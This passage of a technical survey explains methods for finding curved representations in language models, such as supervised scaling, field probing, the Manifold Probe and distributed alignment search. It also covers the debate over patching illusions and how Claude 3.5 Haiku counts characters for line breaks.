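where the sum runs over pairs of inputs, x is an activation, y is its known value, and d is the distance under the proposed shape. Tiblias and colleagues then compare distances on data not used to fit W:

S = Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

They call S the stress. It is zero for a perfect fit, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

The weekdays are a small example. If they lie on a line, the distance between two days is the number of steps from one to the other, while on a circle it is the number of steps by the shorter way round. The last column gives the straight-line distances between the days on the ideal circle of radius 1.

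| From Monday to | Line | Circle | Distance in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Friday | 4 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Saturday | 5 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Sunday | 6 | 1 | 0.87 |

The two shapes agree up to Thursday, so data from the first four days alone could not distinguish them as clearly. Sunday distinguishes them best, because in the data it is as close to Monday as Tuesday is, and no linear projection that keeps the other days in reasonable places can move it six steps from Monday.

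Fitting W to all 21 pairs of days gives a stress of 0.01 for the circle and 0.16 for the line. In the best fit for the line, Monday and Sunday are only 1.9 apart, and this pair accounts for more than half of the error. The circle's stress isn't zero because steps are measured along the rim, while the data are straight-line distances. If the seven days instead lay evenly along a straight line, the line would have a stress of 0 and the circle 0.22.

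W can't rearrange these points much because they lie in a plane. In a real model, W would be as flexible as any supervised probe and could map seven daily averages onto either shape. Holding out some sentences for each day would only partly solve this, because every day would still appear in the training data. A stricter test would hold out Thursday altogether and check whether its activations land between Wednesday's and Friday's.

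Tiblias and colleagues mostly studied variables with more values. They gave several language models short texts about three people, each with a date or duration, followed by a question. At the last word of the question, calendar dates fitted a circle best, years of historical events usually fitted a semicircle, and intervals between repeated actions fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. They caution that the intervals in their data were logarithmically spaced, which may explain the logarithmic spacing on the line.

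The best shape also depended on the question. The same birth dates formed a circle when the model had to find the oldest person, and separate clusters when it had to find the one born in summer. So a shape found at one token for one task may not be the model's only representation of dates.

Many scores were close together. For cities around the world, Tiblias and colleagues reported −log S, which is higher for a better fit. In Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29, a cylinder 2.07 and a flat map 1.93. In the tests on dates and times, they used repeated resampling to decide whether such differences were reliable. When they shuffled the labels, the score for durations fell from 2.17 to 0.47. This is good evidence that the method does not fit a line well to arbitrary labels, but weaker evidence about whether a line fits better than a slight curve.

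To test whether the model used the dates' subspace, researchers added noise to just two dimensions of that subspace, which lowered the model's accuracy. The same amount of noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The method's main weakness is that it can only compare shapes the researcher has thought of, so it will rank one first even if they all fit poorly.

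### Reading a function instead of a number

An ordinary linear probe reads one number from an activation. Linear field probing, which Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, introduced, reads a whole function. Examples include how likely each possible date is, or how good each possible position in a game would be. The probe has a vector Ψ(μ) for every possible value μ, and its output is

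f(x, μ) = x · Ψ(μ)

Each day's position on the weekday circle can serve as a probe vector. Applying all seven probes to the activation for Tuesday gives values that are highest for Tuesday and fall smoothly to their lowest for Friday and Saturday.

Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the probe vectors determines which functions a linear readout can represent. In the weekday example, a circle allows only functions with one hump per week. If an activation represents uncertainty between Tuesday and Friday as the average of the two, the function has a single low hump between Wednesday and Thursday, both of which are wrong. Adding a pair of coordinates that goes round twice a week is enough to produce separate peaks on Tuesday and Friday, so the additional waves in a representation can carry information that the circle alone cannot.

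Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, applied field probing to Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and had it predict the next number. After about 100 numbers, its predictions roughly matched the distribution. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to identify which of nine averages, from 300 to 700, the distribution had. Its accuracy was 87 per cent at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

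They found three signs that the nine probe vectors formed a continuous field. Vectors for nearby averages were similar, the vector for 350 could be estimated from those for its neighbours, and a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the range. The last result suggests that the relevant direction changes along the curve. Probe vectors for unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, need not be ordered in this way.

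However, the probe vectors may not have the same shape as the activations. A probe's direction depends on what distinguishes one value from the others, including the noise that must be filtered out. Sarfati and colleagues found a strongly curved set of activations, but a few directions captured most of the variation among the probe vectors. Field probing also needs labelled data and a choice of values to train on, and high accuracy does not show that the model uses the same function.

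### Separating a curve from everything else

A central point of *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) is that the direction used to read a variable from an activation can differ from the direction along which the network stores it. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, (z + n, n), where z is the variable of interest and n is unrelated content. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers z exactly, so the reading direction is (1, −1). But increasing z by 1 changes only the first coordinate, so the network stores z along (1, 0). Plots and interventions should therefore use the storage direction.

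Modell's Manifold Probe therefore has two stages. The first finds functions f of the known variable that a linear readout can predict well. It minimises

Σ ( f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b )² + penalties

where w and b define the readout. The penalties keep w small and f smooth, and f must have a fixed variance so that it can't simply be zero. Later functions must be uncorrelated with earlier ones. For weekdays on an ideal circle, the first two would be a sine and a cosine. The second stage uses ordinary regression to find the direction u along which the activations change with each function. Together they give the curve

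φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

An ordinary probe for the year tests only whether the year itself is linearly readable, while the Manifold Probe also finds other functions of the year that are. In Llama 2 7B, Modell fitted it to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half for training and half for testing. The most predictable function was close to the year itself. Modell then rotated the first five functions to make each as localised as possible, and the rotated functions roughly separated decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out single states. The most predictable function of location was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, so latitude and longitude are not necessarily the best coordinates for describing the model's map.

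Modell also added points from the fitted time curve to the model's activations, which made it more likely to give release years near the chosen target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20. This supports the claim that the curve affects the model's answers, at least in the earlier layers.

The method assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the activation. In the example above, if n tends to rise by 0.5 whenever z rises by 1, the second stage finds (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), because it attributes the change in n to z. Release dates could easily violate this assumption if, for example, older works in the data were mostly books and newer ones mostly songs. Modell also estimates that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, or a preliminary PCA that could discard part of the curve.

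### Assumptions and blind spots

These methods have mostly been applied to different models and scored in different ways, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Choosing a method depends more on whether the researcher already has a variable in mind and on which assumption is easiest to defend.

| Method | Needs in advance | Assumes | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizer | Block size and number of active blocks | A few flat subspaces add up to each activation | Concepts that training divides between blocks |
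| Mixture of factor analysers | Number of regions and directions per region | Each activation lies near one of many Gaussian clouds | Rings inside a region, curves across several regions, and many concepts varying at once |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Number of units and how many directions they can combine | A few quadratic functions capture the important structure | The difference between x and −x |
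| Subspace partition | Starting block size and threshold for merging | Variables occupy perpendicular, nearly independent subspaces | Small features and overlapping variables |
| Supervised multi-dimensional scaling | Labels and candidate shapes | A linear projection reveals the right distances | Any shape not on the list |
| Linear field probing | Labels and a range of values | A linear readout varies smoothly with the value | The shape in which the activations themselves lie |
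| Manifold Probe | Labels and many examples | The variable is independent of other content and its curve is smooth | Sudden jumps, and contamination from correlated content |

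## How can one show that a subspace carries a variable, and how can the test mislead?

Any of these methods can find a subspace that the network does not use. The usual test is to patch the subspace and see whether the output changes as expected. Researchers can also search directly for a subspace that passes this test. The search can find variables that the network uses, but it can also find a subspace that passes because patching it activates a normally inactive pathway from input to output.

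### Replacing part of an activation

Let h_base be the network's activation on one input, and let h_source be its activation on the input that supplies the new value. Patching a single direction v of length 1 gives

h = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The value along v now comes from the source, while everything perpendicular to v stays the same. For a subspace, put perpendicular directions of length 1 into the columns of a matrix V:

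h = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying by VVᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Rotating the axes inside the subspace leaves VVᵀ unchanged, so it doesn't matter which two axes one uses for the plane of the weekdays.

Both coordinates need to be patched together, because patching them separately can produce a point off the circle. On the ideal weekday circle, which has radius 1, combining Monday's first coordinate (1.00) with Wednesday's second (0.97) gives a point about 1.4 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching coordinates separately will eventually produce points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes.

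### Searching for the subspace with DAS

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to patch. The researcher first writes down a causal model, a small algorithm that could solve the task, with at least one named intermediate variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher specifies the algorithm before locating it in the network.

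In a small example by Geiger and colleagues, a network computes whether two inputs are both true. The algorithm stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks whether both are true. The network encodes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.8.

On the input (false, true), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (true, true) they are 0.60 and 1.28. If V₁ takes its value from (true, true) while V₂ keeps its value from (false, true), the algorithm's answer becomes "true". Copying only the first hidden value from (true, true) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". But if we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with its value from (true, true) and rotate again, the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". The network does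 follow the algorithm, but each variable is spread over both hidden units.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. Let R be an orthonormal matrix, which changes the axes without stretching anything, and let D keep the first k of the new coordinates and set the rest to zero. The patched activation is

h = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

This is the same subspace patch as before, with the first k rows of R as its directions. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer y* that should follow when the variable takes its source value. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only R, to minimise

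L(R) = −average of log p(y* | base input, h)

where p is the probability that the patched network gives to y*. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the patched network's answer is y*. The researcher has to choose k in DAS, while a later version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace as well.

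Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives four objects and classifies whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal. An algorithm that first checks each pair for equality fitted the network's first layer with up to 100 per cent accuracy, while the best match with individual neurons reached 73 per cent. They also checked whether the subspace for "the first two are equal" just stored which object came first. That alternative scored 51 per cent, about the same as guessing.

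The same check gave a different result for a language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that scored perfectly for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that subspace could be split into smaller ones for the identities of the two words, with scores of 97 to 98 per cent. The model could have been storing the two words side by side and working out their relation later. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network has already calculated it. These scores also come from the pairs used to train R, so they are little evidence of how well the subspaces would work on new inputs.

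Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. It couldn't raise the score above chance in small ones, which they took as evidence that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure. But it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers of the input. This is a reason to treat a high score as weaker evidence in a very large activation space, where DAS has many more directions to search.

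### How patching can switch on an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a successful patch can be misleading even in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

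Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5.

| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. An activation's value along it is the sum of the first two units divided by √2, which is 1/√2 for x = 1 and 5/√2 for x = 5. To make up the difference of 4/√2, the patch adds 2 to each of the two units. The change in the first unit doesn't affect the output, but the second unit rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of 2, so it adds 4 to the output.

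The diagonal combines the first unit, which is causally disconnected (it differs between inputs but can't affect the output), with the second, which is dormant (it could affect the output but never varies on real inputs). Patching the diagonal uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the diagonal carries x, although the third unit still holds 1 and the intact network never uses the second.

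The plane of the first two units contains the diagonal, yet patching the whole plane has no effect. This is a warning sign, because if a small subspace carried the variable, patching a larger subspace that contains it should normally work at least as well.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. In sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", the model has to continue with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that some attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 encode in their output whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name.

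Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block that transforms each token's activation separately. The earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so disconnected directions, which have no effect on the output, span at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, as it should after a successful patch.

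| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

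The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the small network. Patching it alone has a clear effect, but most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP has no useful effect. A 100-dimensional subspace showed the same pattern, so adding dimensions does not prevent the misleading result. When Makelov and colleagues repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is strong evidence that the direction reflects the MLP's position in the network more than what the MLP has learned.

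The residual-stream direction is their successful example. Removing the part that the main later heads ignore changes little, and the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one those heads are most sensitive to. The only heads that write position information along it are those that the earlier research had identified. The residual stream is also a bottleneck, because everything that earlier layers have added at that token has to pass through it. By contrast, the signal can bypass an MLP, so a direction inside the MLP can be dormant.

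Their other case was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one DAS direction in an MLP, using the activation from a sentence about the Colosseum, could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation. They also showed that a well-known method of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

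### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They start from the same small network, where everyone agrees that the third unit carries x. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because it is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which they do not. Patching only the second part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test used to reject the MLP direction would therefore also class this direction as an illusion, even though it carries x.

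The output is 1.8 only if the second part keeps its reduced length. Patching normally uses directions of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling does the same for the diagonal, because the output depends on just one direction, and removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves that one. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, so it looks *less* illusory than the sound direction. Either way, the test can't show which direction is sound in this network, which supports the reply's main point.

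Activations vary along many directions that later layers ignore, and a network can encode a variable partly along them. Modell's Manifold Probe relies on a similar fact, that the direction in which a network stores a variable can differ from the one that reads it out. So even a sound representation will normally have a large disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, but they consider them facts about the geometry of representations that a good method ought to find.

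Wu and colleagues also argue that the two practical cases come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and scored DAS. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right about 92 per cent of the time. They take this to mean that DAS correctly found nothing. They consider the gap between scores a misleading measure because it can roughly halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

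That example doesn't fit the GPT-2 result well. The average gap was about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing the gap by 46.7 per cent still leaves the right name favoured by roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several heads carry the position signal, so one component can matter even if it changes few answers on its own. The patch had a real effect, but a weak one by the standard DAS users normally apply.

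The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to fit an algorithm that returns the source's answer whatever the question, and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues would have trained on many facts and tested on others. The experiment still shows that patching one direction can change an answer in a layer where patching the whole MLP does not, but it is poor evidence about a DAS search done properly.

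Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name's position and got almost the same results, switching about 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The two groups disagree mainly about what to conclude. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation, and that the MLP could contain two meaningful subspaces that normally cancel each other out. In their small network, rotating the hidden units even makes the diagonal look like the natural carrier of x. They think real cancellation is less likely, partly because the effect persists when the weights are random, and Wu and colleagues don't account for that result in their reply.

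So a successful patch does not by itself show that the intact network uses a direction, although having a disconnected part is not enough reason to dismiss the direction either. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking the result by other means, such as finding which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### Joining two unrelated directions

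The dispute over GPT-2 was about where the network stores a variable that it certainly uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure, in which DAS supports an algorithm that the network doesn't follow at all.

Their thought experiment starts with an English language model that has a direction for whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It then adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a direction halfway between the new neuron and the verb direction passes a patching test for an absurd rule, under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The gender neuron differs between the two inputs, and patching along the halfway direction carries that difference into the verb direction, which changes the output.

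They call the result a parasite feature. The verb direction varies whenever the model chooses a verb, so a search for dormant directions, which are silent on real inputs, would miss the problem. Real models have no such added neuron, but they often have directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the behaviour in question. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS.

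They conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. A parasite feature joins directions that work independently in the network, but they acknowledge that independence is hard to define in a deep network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under matching interventions, this does not show where in the network each variable is.

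### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, which can find only flat subspaces. A more flexible map might find variables that a network stores nonlinearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm.

Two of these assumptions help explain why. Different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible answer must have some activation that leads to it. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from the activation and put it in a coordinate of its own. After the swap, the inverse map can send the new combination to an activation that produces the required answer. The map therefore does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce distinct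 activations and be able to produce each answer.

Their experiments show this can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also reached over 80 per cent on the task of comparing object pairs in small networks with random weights. In trained networks, the differences between layers that Geiger and colleagues had reported on that task disappeared once the maps were powerful enough.

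As a language model trained, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map might indicate how directly the network represents a variable. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps could miss variables, while unrestricted maps find them everywhere.

Curvature alone is no reason to use a non-linear map. Many curved features lie mostly in a few dimensions, so a rotation can isolate them. A circle lies in a plane, for example, and the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies mostly in six dimensions.

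### Activations outside their natural range

In the small network with three hidden units, patching the diagonal produced the values 3, 2 and 1, which no real input can produce because the second unit is always zero for real inputs. Grant and colleagues examined how often interventions create such unnatural activations. They compared natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

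The unnatural part can't affect the output if later layers don't use it, though it could still matter for a claim about what happens inside those layers. The test can mislead when the unnatural part activates something that real inputs don't.

Grant and colleagues built a small example with two classes, A and B. The network has three hidden units and outputs A if their total is above zero. Real inputs of class A activate either the first unit or the second, and never the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B makes the network output A. But for one of the two kinds of class-B input, only the third unit is active after the addition, so the network gives the right answer through a unit that plays no role in recognising real inputs of class A.

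A patch that produces an unnatural activation can also leave the answer unchanged on every input the researcher tries but change it on others. Testing every possible context is infeasible, so the researcher may miss these changes.

Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a penalty to the DAS training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of all the variables. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange accuracy. In artificial data, a version of the penalty used alone reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. This version also worked better when they applied the learned map to classes left out of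 training.

The penalty reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since even a small departure can activate an unused pathway. It also protects less against parasite features, because the direction that changes the output varies on real inputs. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, partly because what counts as harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

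### Controls in a study of language subspaces

Comparing a subspace with suitable alternatives can expose some of these problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for subspaces that supposedly encode which language a text is in. Earlier work had suggested that suppressing such a subspace in a model's middle layers improves its mathematics in other languages, perhaps because differences between languages interfere with reasoning. The paper used mathematics problems in eleven languages and four open models of seven to nine billion parameters.

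They estimated the subspace in two independent ways. One averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions along which the eleven averages differ. The other takes the activations for each version of a problem, subtracts the average over all the problem's translations, and runs PCA on what is left. If both give similar subspaces, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

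One study estimated subspaces in two ways, from averages and from individual problems, and measured how much of the change in an activation each subspace captured when the same problem appeared in another language. With ten dimensions, both kinds of subspace captured least around the middle of the network and more towards the end. At the layers where they captured least, tested on problems from a different collection than the one used to find them, the subspaces from averages captured 24 to 45 per cent of the change and those from individual problems captured 30 to 46 per cent.

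A random subspace is a weak control, because activations hardly vary along most directions. In one layer of Qwen2.5, 100 random dimensions captured 2.8 per cent of the change, compared with 74 per cent for the 100 best dimensions from individual problems. Punglia and colleagues therefore added a stronger control, ordinary PCA on the activations with no language labels. At the weakest layers of two of the four models, its top ten directions captured slightly more than the subspace based on averages (26.5 against 24.0 per cent, and 34.6 against 32.8 per cent). So much of what looked specific to language was where activations vary most. The method based on individual problems captured more than this control in all four models, so it may have found something more specific.

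They next removed each subspace and tried to read the language from what remained. When they removed the subspace based on averages, the accuracy of a probe trained on the original activations fell to between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the models. Removing the label-free PCA directions also lowered its accuracy substantially in those models, while removing a random subspace did not lower it at all. A new probe, trained after the removal, still identified the language more than 99.7 per cent of the time, so although the subspaces carry information about language, plenty of it lies outside them.

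The effect on the answers needed a separate control. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 ways of altering the subspaces in Qwen2.5 and counted how often its answers were correct, in the requested language, or both.

| Intervention | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Most answers with both | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

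The intervention with the highest accuracy often made the model answer in the wrong language. Only one of the 37 interventions increased the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. It did so by 1.60 points, and a gain that small could easily be luck when it is the best of so many attempts.

To see whether a change of language could explain the higher accuracy, they left the activations alone and changed the prompt. The problem stayed in its original language, but the worked examples and the answer cue were in Chinese. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by an average of 3.42 points across nine other languages, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. Switching language is therefore enough to produce a gain of this size, so the improvement from altering the subspace is not good evidence that language information had been interfering with the model's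 reasoning.

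## How does a language model count characters with a curve in six dimensions?

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and language models trained on such text learn where to break the lines. In a study first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the lengths of individual tokens to the choice between another word and a newline (the token for a line break). Their study is the fullest account so far of a network computing with a curved feature.

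In one prompt, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so eight are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the word would be "tin", which would fit. People can see at a glance whether a word fits, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which doesn't include the tokens' lengths or the line width. It has to count the characters since the last newline, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

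Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude usually predicted newlines in the right places.

### A good probe and a misleading picture

A linear probe can recover Claude's character count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the count lies on a twisting curve in six dimensions. Similarly, height alone tells you which step of a spiral staircase someone is on. But the probe does not capture the curve's twisting, which the model needs later.

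The researchers made little progress at first, when they used only probes and patching. They were fitting one-dimensional probes, had not separated the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to represent the width only at newlines. A crosscoder helped. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several layers at once. Among its ten million features, ten rose and fell smoothly with the character count. Two of these are active at most counts, and the range each feature covers gets wider as the count rises. At the word "called", for example, one feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active. Reconstructing the activations from these ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

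SAEs often tile curved features this way, but this tiling was unusually stable. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary did not simply cut it into smaller pieces. Some features did split by line width. Of three that were active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responded at every line width, one mainly in long lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

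The single curve is therefore partly a result of averaging over line widths. *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026) averaged the activations of two open models separately for each combination of position and width. It treated the roughly 2,300 resulting points as a surface. Its methods for finding edges gave higher scores where that surface should end, such as at the start of a line or at the narrowest width.

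### Why the curve ripples

If a model gave each of 150 character counts its own perpendicular direction, it would need 150 dimensions, and the vector for 42 would be no more similar to the vector for 43 than to the one for 140. The model could instead place all the counts along a single direction, but neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart to be distinguishable despite noise. With equal spacing, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer processes them, which removes much of the information in a vector's length.

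A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. To avoid the complication of two ends, suppose that 100 counts form a ring, with count n at angle θ = 3.6n degrees. On a plain circle of radius 1, neighbouring counts are 0.063 apart. Now add a constant coordinate and a pair of coordinates that goes round twice:

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbouring vectors are now 0.089 apart, about 41 per cent further than before. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts changes as follows.

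| Counts apart | Plain circle | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 30 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 40 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 50 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In five dimensions, similarity falls faster at first, which makes nearby counts easier to distinguish. It then goes below zero and comes back up, because there are too few dimensions for it to stay at zero, which would be ideal. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and found it in Claude's average activations and in the directions of their probes and the ten features.

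They reproduced the rippling in two ways without a language model. First, they took vectors in 150 dimensions that were similar only to their neighbours, and kept the five strongest components. This gives the best possible five-dimensional approximation of the intended similarities, and the approximation shows ringing. Second, they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

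Ripples are an efficient way to fit many ordered values into a small space, but smooth data produce waves in principal components anyway, so the ripples don't prove that the model formed them for that purpose. Comparing layers gives better evidence. Over the first four layers, each count's representation became less similar to its neighbours' and the ringing grew stronger, as one would expect if the extra bending helps the model tell counts apart. The resolution is still limited, since probes trained to pick the exact count after the second layer had a typical error of five characters.

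### Many heads build the count

Attention heads do most of the counting. A head calculates a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It then takes the dot product of each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The larger the dot product, the more weight the head gives to the token with that key. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output for the token is the weighted sum of the value vectors.

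Gurnee and colleagues give a simple design for counting characters with one attention head. Suppose each token since the last newline gets a weight of 0.05 and the newline gets the rest. The newline contributes nothing to the output, while every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length equal to the token's number of characters. After tokens of 4, 7 and 3 characters, the output has length 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. The output's length is proportional to the character count for up to 20 tokens, at which point their weights add up to 1 and the newline's weight is zero.

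Claude's heads work more roughly, and each covers part of the line. One head in the first layer gives nearly all its weight to the newline for about four tokens after it. Its output then favours character counts of 5 to 20 over counts of 30 to 80, because so few tokens rarely contain 30 characters. After about eight tokens, the newline has no weight and the output favours a count of 40, which is eight tokens of five characters each. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens it reads are short and raises it if they are long.

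Other heads switch over at different points in the line of text. On average, each first-layer head's output moves along an almost straight path, but the paths point in different directions and the heads switch at different points, so the sum of their outputs follows a curve. The outputs of five first-layer heads together predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97, as the second layer refined the first layer's estimate.

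It would be hard to make such a curve with a single head because its output is only a weighted sum of linear functions of its inputs. MLPs could add curvature too, but the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis because attention heads affected the count representation four times as much.

### Rotating one curve against another

At each newline, the model also represents the length of the line that just ended, on a separate but similar curve. To detect that the current line is nearly full, it has to compare the current character count on one curve with the previous line's length on the other.

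If the model represented the character count and the line width as single numbers, an attention head could only multiply them, apart from scaling and shifting. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give a product of 2,100, with eight characters left on the line. A count of 70 and a width of 140 give 9,800, with half the line left. No threshold on the product could detect the end of the line at every width.

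Two dimensions are enough to solve this. Put count i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and width k at 2k degrees. The dot product is then cos(2(k − i)), which is largest when the line is exactly full. If the head first rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, the dot product becomes

cos(2(k − i) − 10°)

The head's attention score is largest when five characters are left on the line, whatever the line's width. The rotation is linear, so the weights that produce the head's queries and keys can include it.

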